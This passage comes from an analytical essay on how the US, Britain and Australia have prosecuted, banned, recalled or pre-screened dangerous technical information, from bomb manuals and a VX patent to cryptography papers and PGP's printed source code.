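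Part of Agee's reasoning is weak. He wrote that "but for Arthur's instruction, Buckshot could not commit his intended crime". Buckshot was working for the FBI, and somebody who did have such a plan could have found instructions elsewhere, including in the manuals Arthur sold. The better argument comes from accomplice law, under which a man who hands a gun to someone he knows to be a murderer is guilty even if the murderer could easily have bought one elsewhere.

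Judge Roger Gregory dissented. He did not think Arthur's own lesson deserved protection, but he worried about other speakers, because the section covers any information "pertaining to, in whole or in part" the making or use of explosives, and courts had held that even gasoline can count as one. He imagined a professor who lectures on combustion after receiving a threatening letter from someone who might attend, and a publisher of a demolition manual who hears that one reader has violent plans. Both might keep quiet, although neither wants anyone to get hurt. Gregory also noted that courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and that the Paladin ruling had left open whether knowledge without intent was enough.

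Agee replied that the speaker must know of the plan when he speaks. If someone sends a book to ten people and one then announces he will use it for an attack, the sender has committed no crime. Agee also read the second offence as applying to specified recipients rather than to information "sent out into the ether". These points answer most of Gregory's examples, but not the professor who receives the letter before the lecture. The professor can cancel the lecture, exclude the man if he can identify him, or trust a jury to see that the lecture was not meant for him. Most professors would probably call the police and carry on, although Gregory is right that a cautious one might not.

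Five weeks later the same court vacated the judgment against Ali al-Timimi, a Muslim lecturer in Virginia who had spent years in prison or on home confinement because he urged a group of young men to go abroad and fight after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Wynn (2026), writing for a unanimous three-judge panel, said that the government may not imprison people for speech outside a few narrow categories, such as incitement. Together, the two decisions mean that a speaker in these five states may have more protection when he urges strangers to go to war than when he gives a technical lesson to one man whose plans he knows.

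### How often prosecutors have used the statute

There have been few prosecutions under section 842(p), though nobody seems to publish a count. At the hearing in Arthur's appeal, a lawyer acknowledged that the case appeared to be one of the first brought under the second offence, which was then 26 years old. Prosecutors have used the first offence more often.

An early defendant was Sherman Austin, a young anarchist in California whose website hosted a guide to explosives that another teenager had written. He pleaded guilty and in 2003 was sentenced to a year in prison. A university computer scientist republished the same guide as a protest and was never charged. That difference is to be expected under a law based on intent, but critics saw it as proof that the government disliked Austin's politics. The case fits Larabee's thesis about the holder of a manual quite well.

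Later sentences have mostly been longer. Jarrett Smith, a soldier in Kansas, received two and a half years in 2020 for giving bomb-making information to an undercover agent. Beau Merryman of Texas, then 21, received 41 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Marion County Man Sentenced for Distributing Bombmaking Instructions* (2022). Marlonn Hicks of Indiana received 15 years for distributing information on explosives, intending it to be used in a violent crime, according to the department's *Indiana Man Sentenced to 15 Years for Distributing Information on Explosives*.

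In May 2026 a judge in Brooklyn also sentenced Michail Chkhikvishvili, a Georgian who led a neo-Nazi group, to 15 years in prison. He had pleaded guilty to soliciting hate crimes and to distributing information about making bombs and a poison, according to AP's *Neo-Nazi leader gets 15 years for recruiting violent attacks*. Prosecutors had little difficulty showing intent, because he had been trying to recruit people for attacks. The statute is much more useful against defendants like him, who explain what the instructions are for, than against someone who publishes a manual without saying why.

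### How Britain punishes the reader

In the United Kingdom, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 it has also been an offence to view such information online. A person can be convicted without having passed the information on, and prosecutors do not have to show that he is a terrorist or planned to use it.

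Read literally, section 58 would cover a railway timetable. The courts narrowed it in two steps. In *R v K* (2008) the Court of Appeal held that the information must be of practical help to a terrorist, and that merely encouraging terrorism is not enough. On that basis it quashed the conviction of Samina Malik, a shop assistant at Heathrow who wrote violent poems and called herself the "Lyrical Terrorist". She had received a suspended sentence in 2007 for a collection of documents, some practical and some only propaganda, and the jury might have convicted her over the propaganda.

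In *R v G* (2009) the House of Lords, then the highest court, decided what prosecutors must prove and what counts as a "reasonable excuse". The information must by its nature call for an explanation, which excludes timetables and street maps even if they would be useful to a terrorist. The defendant must have had control of the document and known what kind of information was in it. If prosecutors prove this and the defendant produces some evidence of a reasonable excuse, they must also disprove the excuse beyond reasonable doubt to convict him.

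G was a prisoner with schizophrenia who had collected material on explosives. He said he did it to annoy the prison staff, who he believed were provoking him. The Court of Appeal had thought his illness could make this a reasonable excuse. The Lords disagreed, because an illness might explain why he did it without making the reason a good one. They would not list acceptable excuses, and said judges should normally leave the question to the jury unless no jury could reasonably accept the excuse.

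The lack of a list was awkward for anyone with an unusual but innocent reason to read such material. In 2008 police in Nottingham arrested a postgraduate student, Rizwaan Sabir, over an al-Qaeda training manual that the US government had made public. He was using it for his research on terrorism. The police held him for six days, released him without charge and later paid him £20,000 in a settlement.

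When Parliament revised section 58 in 2019, it added journalism and academic research as examples of a reasonable excuse. It also protected people who did not know, and had no reason to believe, that a document contained such information. But the same law raised the maximum sentence from 10 years to 15 and extended the offence to online viewing. The government had first proposed to punish only people who viewed material three or more times, then dropped that condition, so a single viewing can now be enough. The United Nations' expert on privacy, Joseph Cannataci, had said that even the three-view version went too far towards "thought crime".

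### *The Anarchist Cookbook* in British courts

Juries have sometimes acquitted people charged with owning *The Anarchist Cookbook*. In 2007 prosecutors charged a 17-year-old from West Yorkshire who had a copy among other material. He said he was a prankster interested in fireworks and smoke bombs, and a jury acquitted him in October 2008. In 2017 another jury acquitted Josh Walker, a former student who had been to Syria to fight against Islamic State. Police had found a partial printed copy in his room when he came home. He said he had used it for a role-playing game at his university society and forgotten about it.

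Sellers are at greater risk of punishment. Terence Brown of Portsmouth ran a business compiling manuals, including versions of the *Cookbook*, and selling them on disc. He had no terrorist purpose and said he was selling information that anyone could get free online. A court sentenced him to three years in 2011, and the Court of Appeal upheld his conviction. In the United States, prosecutors would have had to show that he intended his customers to commit violent crimes or knew that one of them planned to. His case is probably the clearest example of how much more British law covers than American law.

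Critics mainly object that section 58 catches teenagers who are curious or like to shock people. Teenagers download things because they are forbidden, and they struggle to give an acceptable reason afterwards. The boy in West Yorkshire went through a year of criminal proceedings before a jury accepted his explanation. In 2021 police charged Rhianan Rudd, a 15-year-old girl from Derbyshire, with terrorism offences that included possessing instructions for weapons. Prosecutors dropped the case after officials concluded that extremists had probably exploited her. She died in 2022, aged 16.

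Prosecutors reply that they do not charge everyone who downloads a manual. The Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to each case, and prosecutors must consider whether a trial would be in the public interest, taking the suspect's age into account. They also say that waiting for proof of a plot can mean acting too late. Some of their young defendants were certainly more than curious. A boy in Cornwall collected his first bomb-making manual at 13 and was soon leading the British branch of a neo-Nazi group. He pleaded guilty to 12 offences, and in 2021 a judge gave him a two-year rehabilitation order instead of custody.

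Judges have had trouble deciding how serious mere possession is. In 2021 a judge in Leicester gave Ben John, a 21-year-old with a large collection of far-right material and bomb-making instructions, a suspended sentence and told him to read Dickens and Jane Austen. In 2022 the Court of Appeal thought this too lenient and sent him to prison for two years.

The prosecutors describe their own behaviour fairly, but in doing so they concede much of the objection. If the section covers harmless teenagers and officials spare most of them, the teenagers' real protection is the officials' good judgment. In his dissent in Arthur's case, Gregory quoted the US Supreme Court's statement that it would not uphold a bad law merely because the government promised to use it responsibly. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a harmless reader depends first on the prosecutor and then on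 a jury.

Recent British proposals deal with both kinds of young suspect. In July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, aged 17, murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport. He later pleaded guilty to the murders and to possessing an al-Qaeda manual, an offence under section 58. The police did not treat the attack as terrorism because they found no ideology behind it. In March 2025 Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism law, recommended a new offence of preparing to kill two or more people, whatever the motive, and ministers accepted the idea. Prosecutors would have to prove an intention to kill, which section 58 does not require.

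The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, proposed youth diversion orders for suspects who seem less dangerous. A court could restrict what a young person does online, or require him to attend a programme, without convicting him. This would be kinder than a terrorism trial, but it could also affect more teenagers, because a court would need less proof to make an order than to convict.

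### How Australia bans a title

Australian officials judge the publication rather than the person who holds it. Under a national code, the Classification Board must refuse to classify any publication that promotes, incites or instructs in matters of crime or violence. Shops cannot legally sell a refused title, and customs officers can seize copies at the border. States and territories enforce the sales ban under their own laws. A publisher, police or customs can ask for a decision, and a separate Review Board hears appeals.

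Unlike films, most books never go to the Board. A publisher has to submit a book only if it is likely to be restricted or refused, and the Board has no staff to read everything in the shops. A chemistry textbook or an engineer's guide to demolition stays on sale because nobody complains about it. Officials are therefore most likely to ban a title that has already attracted attention, the pattern Larabee described in America.

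The rule against instructing in crime also covers material much less serious than bomb instructions. In July 1995 *Rabelais*, the student newspaper of La Trobe University in Melbourne, printed an article on the art of shoplifting that was partly a joke and partly a complaint about capitalism. Retailers objected, and officials refused the issue classification, which banned it. The four editors faced criminal charges. They argued that the article was political speech, but in 1998 the Federal Court rejected their appeal against the ban. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after several other student newspapers had reprinted the article.

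In 2006 the Attorney-General, Philip Ruddock, asked the Review Board to reconsider eight Islamist books that the Classification Board had passed. The Review Board refused classification to two, both by Abdullah Azzam, a preacher who had recruited foreign fighters for the Afghan war of the 1980s. The two books were calls to fight rather than technical manuals, and American courts would almost certainly have protected them. Ruddock still thought the rules too weak, and in 2007 Parliament required the boards to refuse anything that advocates a terrorist act.

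People can still obtain much of what the Board refuses. In most of Australia, a person who already owns a refused book can keep it, but Western Australia forbids possession. The Board's decision applies to a particular edition, while online copies constantly change their titles and contents, and many are on foreign computers. Since 2022 the eSafety Commissioner, the national regulator for online harm, has been able to order websites to remove material that the Board has refused or would refuse. These orders work better against a large company than against an anonymous forum abroad.

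A ban on sales was probably more effective when a shop or a mail-order firm was the only practical source of a manual. Australia has since added criminal penalties for readers. Since January 2024 it has been a federal crime, with a maximum sentence of five years, to use the internet to obtain violent extremist material or to keep material obtained that way. The offence covers material that supports or depicts serious violence and that a reasonable person would think was meant both to advance a political, religious or ideological cause and to help or encourage someone to commit such violence. Journalists and researchers have defences. A technical manual that wasn't meant to advance a cause probably falls outside this offence, so a reader in Sydney may be able to keep a book that could get them prosecuted in London.

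## Can information be taken back once it is on library shelves?

A ban on sales does little about copies already in circulation. Governments have occasionally tried to take dangerous texts back, mostly from libraries, where officials know where to find the copies. British officials did this in 1975 and American officials did it after September 2001, both with material their own governments had published. Patents are easier to control because officials can read an application before anyone prints it.

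### Stopping a patent before publication

During the Second World War the US government kept thousands of inventions secret instead of publishing them as patents. It lifted 6,575 wartime secrecy orders after 1945, according to the encyclopedia article *Invention Secrecy Act*, but the number in force had risen again to nearly 2,400 by 1951. That year Congress made the system permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act.

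Patent Office staff pick out applications that might affect national security and show them to agencies such as the Defense Department and the Energy Department. If an agency head decides that publication would be "detrimental to national security", the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order. It then withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to reveal the invention (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. An inventor who violates the order can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

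A secrecy order lasts for a year, and the agency that requested it can renew it annually by declaring that the national interest still requires secrecy. In a declared war or national emergency, the order stays in force without renewal. The Patent Office lifts an order once the agency no longer wants it, but this doesn't happen often. In the 2017 fiscal year, the office imposed 132 new orders and rescinded 28, or about one in 200 of the 5,680 in force when the year began, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017). At the end of September 2018, 5,792 orders were in force, which the Federation described as the highest total in more than two decades.

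Once their application would otherwise have earned a patent, inventors can claim compensation from the agency for losses caused by secrecy and for any government use of the invention. They can sue if the agency's offer is too low. But they have to prove the loss, which is difficult when the law forbids them to show the invention to possible buyers.

Most secrecy orders cover inventions developed with government support, whose inventors probably expected some secrecy. The harder cases are the "John Doe" orders on private inventors, of which there were 39 in 2017. The Federation of American Scientists noted a decade earlier that these orders seem to infringe private speech, but that nobody had successfully challenged them in court. An inventor under a secrecy order can't tell a journalist what the invention is, whereas *The Progressive*'s editors could rally other newspapers while their case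 went on.

About 50 of the 600,000 patent applications received each year end up under a secrecy order, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), a report on a lawsuit over union rights. That is well below the 2017 figure of 132, so either orders have become rarer or the two figures measure different things. A former commissioner of patents said in the same case that only a few dozen of roughly 10,000 employees handled this work.

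A secrecy order takes effect when only the inventor, perhaps a lawyer, and some officials have the document, so there is very little to recover. Officials haven't released the criteria they now use, and outsiders can't check whether they choose the right inventions. Officials can also change their minds about an old application, as happened in Britain.

### A nerve-agent patent in British libraries

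Britain did not grant patents on classified inventions, but it accepted applications for them and kept those secret. The Ministry of Defence had about 90 such applications in January 1975, according to Hansard (1975), the record of proceedings in Parliament. Until two years earlier, the ministry had also had a 1962 application on making a group of compounds that includes the nerve agent VX.

William Rodgers, a defence minister, gave the history in an answer printed in Hansard. Much about these compounds had become public by 1973, partly because governments had disclosed it while working towards a ban on chemical weapons. In 1971 the Western countries concerned had agreed to declassify the nature of VX. British officials saw no further reason to keep the application secret and published it in February 1974.

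Nobody seems to have objected for almost a year. Then, in January 1975, the *Sunday Times* reported that the patent was freely available. A week later the paper said that the ministry had removed the patent from the Patent Office's files, according to *Cabled Briefs*, a foreign news column in a New Zealand newspaper. Brian Balmer's *A secret formula, a rogue patent and public knowledge about nerve gas* (2006), which draws on government papers declassified since, reports that within ten days officials had withdrawn the library copies and announced a review of declassification, and Rodgers had told Parliament that the government had "never patented VX".

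This was true in a narrow sense, because the patent covered improvements in making a whole group of compounds. Balmer argues that secrecy let officials interpret the patent differently in different places, varying how much extra tacit knowledge they thought a reader would need and how capable they imagined that reader to be. Their public position was uncomfortable, because if the patent revealed so little, there was hardly any reason to remove it from libraries, and if it revealed a lot, leaving it on the shelves for eleven months was a serious failure. The ministry's best defence is probably that it was unsure, and that removing the patent inconvenienced very few people.

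Nobody seems to have published how many copies there were or how many were recovered. The government could remove copies from a public library fairly easily, but patent offices also sell specifications and exchange them with other countries. The government had no practical way to recover a copy that a company had bought in 1974.

The government's first recall, in 1975, left foreign versions of the withdrawn patents on library shelves. In October 1978 *New Scientist* reported that readers could still find information of use to terrorists in British and foreign patents. A trade minister answered in Hansard that the British specifications for the most recently patented substances had been off the shelves since 1975. The British Library withdrew the equivalent foreign specifications, and warned other libraries that held them, only after the magazine's report.

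Journalists noticed the problem both times, and publicity made officials act. Before the *Sunday Times* article, the patent was hard to find unless a reader knew what to look for, because it was one of tens of thousands that Britain published in a year. The article removed that protection, and the recall then showed everyone that the ministry took the matter seriously. Britain did improve its checks under the Patents Act 1977. Examiners looked at every new application for information that could endanger public safety, and they could restrict it before publication.

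### A disc about drinking water

On 5 October 2001, less than a month after the September 11 attacks, the US Geological Survey asked for the destruction of a CD-ROM it had issued in 1999 that described the sources of large public water supplies. An agency spokesman, Butch Kinerney, called it a road map for anyone who wanted to poison the water, according to The Badger Herald (2002), a student newspaper.

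Federal depository libraries, which receive government publications for public use but do not own them, held copies of the USGS disc. The Government Printing Office's *Statement on Request to Withdraw USGS Source-Water CD-ROM from Depository Libraries* (2002) explains that 335 of the 1,310 libraries had chosen to stock it. On 12 October the office's Superintendent of Documents wrote to all 335, telling them to destroy it. He had no legal power to refuse the USGS's request. The office had distributed 230,019 titles since fiscal year 1995 and recalled only 20. Most recalls were for titles that were wrong or out of date, but the USGS wanted the disc withdrawn because its information could help someone do harm.

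The University of Maryland and the University of Arizona destroyed their copies, but the Printing Office did not report how many other copies were destroyed. Its request did not cover any copies outside the deposit programme. A member of the library community soon questioned the request, and the USGS confirmed it on 31 October.

The Printing Office then published its letter in a newsletter for librarians and posted it online, where anyone could read the disc's title and learn that the government wanted it destroyed. Officials could hardly have recalled a title from 335 libraries without naming it, and a story about destroyed library materials would probably have reached the newspapers anyway. But the online notice made the story much easier to find.

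Karen Williams, a librarian at Arizona, was uncomfortable with taking information away from the public. She told a student reporter that next time the library would ask the university's lawyers whether it had to comply, though she suspected that it did. Maryland's libraries said they would obey future requests because the contents of deposit libraries were federal property. Federal ownership lets the government decide what happens to the material, but it doesn't justify destroying it. Of the 20 recalled titles, libraries had returned three to the agencies and taken one off the shelves. Either course would have suited the disc better than destruction, especially since the USGS hoped to reissue it.

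### Reports the government had been selling

In the autumn of 2001 someone sent anthrax through the American post, infecting at least 18 people and killing five. On 13 January 2002 the *New York Times* reported on its front page that the government was selling hundreds of declassified documents on making biological weapons, which it called "cookbooks". Agencies had routinely sold them to historians and researchers, according to HeraldNet's *Germ documents debated*. A retired army colonel, Harry Dangerfield, was preparing a report for the military that would call for reclassifying more than 200 of them.

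By mid-February the government had withdrawn over 6,600 technical reports on biological and chemical weapons for review, according to Secrecy News (2002). That is about thirty times the number that worried Dangerfield. Steven Aftergood, who writes the newsletter, later blamed William Broad's January article for the withdrawal in *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* (Federation of American Scientists, 2006). He wrote that piece when the government closed a website of captured Iraqi documents after a similar article by Broad.

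Nobody seems to have counted the copies already sold, and accounts of the withdrawal mention no attempt to get them back from buyers. The government had only stopped selling the reports. Secrecy News (2002) pointed out in January that President Clinton's rules barred officials from reclassifying information the government had officially released. The Energy Department also held that declassified nuclear weapons information could not be reclassified, although in 1979 the government had reclassified the reports found in the Los Alamos library.

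Later presidents allowed reclassification in some cases. President Bush's order of 2003 permitted it if officials could reasonably recover the information. President Obama's order of 2009 added that they must be able to do so without bringing "undue attention" to it. Officials usually start to worry about documents once a newspaper has found them, and by then this sensible condition is hard to meet.

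People disagreed about whether the reports would have helped an attacker. The *New York Times* said that, despite their age, they could help someone produce the kind of powder in the letters. John Marburger, the White House science adviser, said they reflected an almost 50-year-old picture of biology and that he wasn't sure how useful they were. Secrecy News objected to the word "cookbook" because a report can't easily convey the tacit knowledge that such work requires. It quoted a microbiologist, George Smith, who did not rule out that some of the documents were sensitive but warned that nobody could tell from their titles. Ronald Atlas, president-elect of the American Society for Microbiology, opposed releasing how-to manuals but wanted to keep information available if it could also protect public health.

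The FBI eventually concluded that an army anthrax researcher, Bruce Ivins, had sent the letters. He died in 2008 before any trial. If the FBI was right, the person whose attack prompted the withdrawal did not need a fifty-year-old report.

### What RAND found

The most careful later assessment dealt with maps and other geographic information, which agencies had also been taking off their websites. The USGS and another federal mapping agency asked the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to find out whether such information would help an attacker. Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004), in *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, first considered what an attacker would need to know, then looked at what the government had made public.

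RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) describes a search of more than 5,000 federal web pages, from which researchers picked the 629 data sets that seemed most likely to describe important sites. Fewer than 6 per cent looked useful to an attacker, and the researchers considered none essential to an attack. They also examined more than 300 sources outside the federal government, which often had the same information or better. Only four federal databases were both useful and unavailable elsewhere, and agencies had already restricted all four.

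The full RAND report explains why withholding a map usually achieves little. An attacker choosing a target has many sources, while one planning the attack needs current details that public maps rarely contain. He is more likely to get those by visiting the site, reading a textbook or talking to someone who knows how such sites work. If he can't learn enough about one target, he can pick another or change his method. The researchers made an exception for weak points that are not obvious or widely known, where an unusual document might make a real difference.

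The study delighted advocates of open government. Moulton (2004), in *Government Web Secrecy Doesn't Provide Security*, wrote that it had shown the removals to be unnecessary and unproductive. This goes further than the evidence, because the study identified four databases that agencies had some reason to withdraw. The researchers also did not study what someone might learn by combining data from several sources, and they did not rule out that federal information gave attackers some special benefit. Still, four databases out of 629 is poor support for removing information in bulk, particularly as the researchers had chosen to look where sensitive material was most likely.

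They recommended that officials ask whether the information would be useful to an attacker, whether he could get it elsewhere, and whether the benefit of withholding it outweighs the loss to everyone else. The USGS could make a fair case that its disc would be useful to an attacker, but its own spokesman said there were "a thousand legitimate uses for that data". The agency acted within a month of the attacks, and its public statements give little sign that it had checked whether the same information was available elsewhere.

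### The case for slower access

Kinerney said the USGS would still supply the information to people who could prove a legitimate need, even after the discs were destroyed. "We just don't want to offer it up on a silver platter," he said. Steven Garfinkel, who had run the office that oversees government classification, said people could still request the weapons reports under the Freedom of Information Act but would face delays, according to Neowin's *W.House Withdraws Documents on Germ Warfare*.

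A reader who could once open the disc in a library without giving a reason now has to write to an official and wait. Some people with bad intentions will give up, and others will not want to leave their names. Gerald Epstein, a Defense Department analyst quoted in Secrecy News, made a related argument about obtaining biological weapons. He thought a skilled and patient enemy would probably succeed, but not every would-be attacker is "sophisticated, patient, or rich", so making the attempt harder and more visible could do some good.

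The British MP Bruce Douglas-Mann, who had pursued the patent affair since 1975, wanted to go further. In 1979 he asked for an assurance that anyone who sought such patents in a library would attract enough attention from the security services to be deterred. According to Hansard, Norman St John-Stevas, the minister responsible for libraries, refused to encourage the services "to pounce on people who may be making innocent inquiries". He also worried about censorship and the harm to science and industry if the government interfered with the flow of information.

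If 1,000 people ask for a document and one of them is dangerous, the security services have to check 999 harmless readers to find that person, who may have sent a friend to ask instead. Some of the harmless readers will stop asking. The checks also delay all of them, including a town engineer who needs to know what is upstream of the reservoir.

Slower access is therefore most useful for a text that has few lawful readers and no easy substitute. The nerve-agent patent had few lawful readers, but foreign versions were still on library shelves until 1978. The water disc had many lawful readers, though it may have been more convenient than the alternatives because it held everything in one place. Libraries could have slowed access without destroying the disc, by keeping it behind the desk and asking readers to sign for it. Many librarians would have disliked that too, but the town engineer could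 still have used the disc.

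## How did researchers and journals come to screen their own papers?

Changing a manuscript is much easier than recalling a printed document, provided the author is willing to show it to somebody first. American physicists agreed to do this for papers on fission in 1940, when the war in Europe made it easy to ask. The government made a similar request of cryptographers in the late 1970s, and biologists came under the same pressure after 2001. Neither group was at war, and most expected to publish whatever they found.

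### The National Security Agency and the cryptographers

Cryptography is the science of coding messages so that outsiders can't read them. Until the 1970s governments did almost all of the serious work. In the United States this was the job of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles of a system that lets strangers communicate secretly without first exchanging a key. The NSA acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material, but according to an internal agency history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's magazine, it still "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified". This position resembled the born secret doctrine, but no law like the Atomic Energy Act supported it.

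Mitchel Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) lists the agency's worries. Foreign governments might adopt codes that the agency could not break, or realise that their existing codes were weak. A paper might also expose a weakness in American codes, which would be hard to repair quickly. Some coding machines in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was working on others that had to last until 2030.

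Hellman replied that banks and companies were starting to send valuable information between computers, and that poor commercial codes would themselves endanger the country. He had asked the agency which subjects to avoid, but its staff would not tell him.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium on the subject. He warned that the institute might be breaking the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but told Hellman that the university could defend him in court and could not go to jail for him. Hellman presented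 two graduate students' papers for them, because Stanford would have found the students harder to defend, and the government took no action.

The government's legal position was weak. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the president's science adviser that using the arms export rules against private researchers' ideas was an unconstitutional prior restraint, according to *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984). Protests forced officials to lift secrecy orders on two private inventions the same year. Inman also tried to get a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but the internal history calls his bill "dead on arrival". He could only ask researchers to cooperate.

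### Voluntary review

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. They proposed that authors send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain any objections as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could still ignore the outcome.

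One member, George Davida, dissented. He had invented one of the devices officials had tried to keep secret. He thought a voluntary system might become compulsory, and that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge directly useful for real codes.

Pierce argued in 1984 that the system had failed because the researchers it was meant for had "all but officially ignored" it. He took that phrase from a book published in 1982, and Wallerstein's figures from the same year suggest otherwise. By then the NSA had handled about 46 papers, in a field that produced fewer than 100 a year. It thought two of them affected national security, and everyone involved agreed on how to settle both cases. The system was still running in 1989, when a spokeswoman said the agency approved about 93 per cent of the papers it received (Markoff, 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*).

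Markoff's article was about a paper on fast, cheap encryption by Ralph Merkle, one of the students Hellman had spoken for in 1977. Merkle now worked for Xerox, which said that the NSA had asked it not to publish the paper, though the agency said it had no record of a review. A colleague who had received a copy for comment gave it to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites around the world. Merkle disagreed with what Gilmore had done, but Gilmore had broken no criminal law. If the NSA did make a request, it made it to Xerox, and several other people already had the paper.

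Inman recalled that voluntary review lasted about ten years and then "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. Wallerstein had more or less predicted this, because he thought the arrangement suited a field with a few dozen researchers who mostly knew one another, few troublesome papers, and a single agency that understood the work. By the 1990s cryptography no longer met these conditions, which biology had never met.

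Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the damage was smaller than the NSA had feared because foreigners had been slow to adopt the new codes. He also said that if he had the decision again, he would want to know how quickly good codes could reach American companies, and he mentioned the theft of design information on the F-35 fighter. This is one man's recollection, but it is more believable because it goes against the position he took at the time.

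### A book could leave the country but a disk could not

American law also treated encryption software as a weapon, so exporting it required a State Department licence. In February 1994 an engineer, Philip Karn, asked the department about *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier with computer code printed in its fifth part. Officials replied within three weeks that they had no authority over the book. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, and they classed it as a "defense article", the legal term for military equipment.

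Karn sued. The government admitted that people could use the printed code to encrypt messages, but said that a disk was much easier to use. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Richey (1996) ruled that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the department's decision and called Karn's constitutional claims "meritless". The disk was indeed more convenient, but it saved only a few days of typing in the code and correcting mistakes, which takes patience more than skill.

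Scanners soon saved readers most of that work. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. It quickly spread abroad, and customs officials investigated him for three years before closing the case in January 1996 without charges. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's entire code as a book. Zimmermann explained in *Author's preface to the book* (1995) that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of something that anyone could find in a library. The publisher asked the State Department to confirm that the book was exempt, got no answer, told the department it would go ahead anyway, and still got no answer. Zimmermann testified in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann* that he had heard informally that the three agencies involved could not agree.

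In December 1996 another federal judge disagreed with Richey's view of the First Amendment. Patel (1996) held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* that requiring a licence for speech about encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. Three weeks later the government moved most encryption products to the Commerce Department's control. A mailing-list message, *Re: Crypto Rules* (1996), reproduces the new rule, which still allowed code to be exported freely in print but not on a disk or CD-ROM. Its author found it "curious" that officials had kept this distinction.

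PGP's publishers took advantage of it. *The History of Code is Free Speech* (Hoffman, 2020) describes how Hoffman and the company's lawyers decided in 1997 to print the new version in a typeface designed for scanners. Activists bought the books, 12 volumes with 6,000 pages of code, and took them to Norway to scan, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. Ståle Schumacher, who ran the project, said that PGP's makers had no part in it. They may have had no part in the scanning, but Hoffman's account shows that they had planned for it.

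Somebody had already put the program on a Dutch server, presumably illegally, before the printed code left the country. The books let Europeans use the program without relying on an illegal export. The exemption for print was easy to defend as a protection for free speech, but it made the control on disks nearly pointless. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control Regulations* (2000) lifted most of the controls and allowed companies to export any encryption product to private customers.

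### How classification became the main control

The quarrel over codes was part of a wider argument about whether the Soviet Union was benefiting from American university research. Officials had applied the export rules to scientific meetings inside the United States because foreigners might be in the audience. In August 1982, according to Pierce, they threatened penalties to get more than 100 unclassified papers removed from an optical engineering conference in San Diego.

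A National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, reported on the problem a few weeks later. The Corson report accepted that the Soviets were acquiring a good deal of American technology, but found that open university research accounted for very little of it. The panel recommended leaving most research free, classifying the little that needed protection, and recognizing a small grey area of work that was sensitive but not secret. The agency funding such work could ask to see a manuscript when the author submitted it to a journal and could request changes, but the researchers would decide whether to publish. The cryptographers already had a similar arrangement.

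President Reagan's government adopted a simpler rule in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985) covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to industrial development. The products of this research were to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded work at universities and laboratories, the government was to classify it, and each agency had to consider whether classification was needed before awarding the money.

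Scientists were relieved. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, in *Physics Today*, called the directive a milestone but added that its worth would be shown only in practice. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum. The directive did allow restrictions under other laws, most obviously the export rules.

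The directive set a clear rule that researchers could normally publish their work if nobody had classified it. But it made little provision for results that officials wanted to share with some foreign scientists and keep from everyone else, a gap that was minor in 1985 but mattered a great deal in 2012.

### Mousepox and the editors' statement

In early 2001 the *Journal of Virology* published a paper by Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Australia. They had been looking for a way to control mice, which periodically ruin harvests there, and had accidentally made a mouse virus much deadlier. The virus does not harm people, but critics worried that someone might try something similar with one that does.

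The researchers had hesitated before publishing, but went ahead partly to warn others that such a thing could happen. Hobbs and Dodd had made much the same argument about locks. The argument is weaker here, because a new vaccine takes years and may not work. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about viruses in general, citing HIV, which still has no vaccine.

The anthrax letters that autumn made such papers look more alarming. In 2002 another team reported building poliovirus in the laboratory, which Hagendorff mentions as a source of fears about bioterrorism. In January 2003 a group of editors and scientists met in Washington to agree on a response, and their statement appeared the following month in *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals. The group included Ronald Atlas, the microbiologist who had commented on the withdrawn weapons reports a year earlier.

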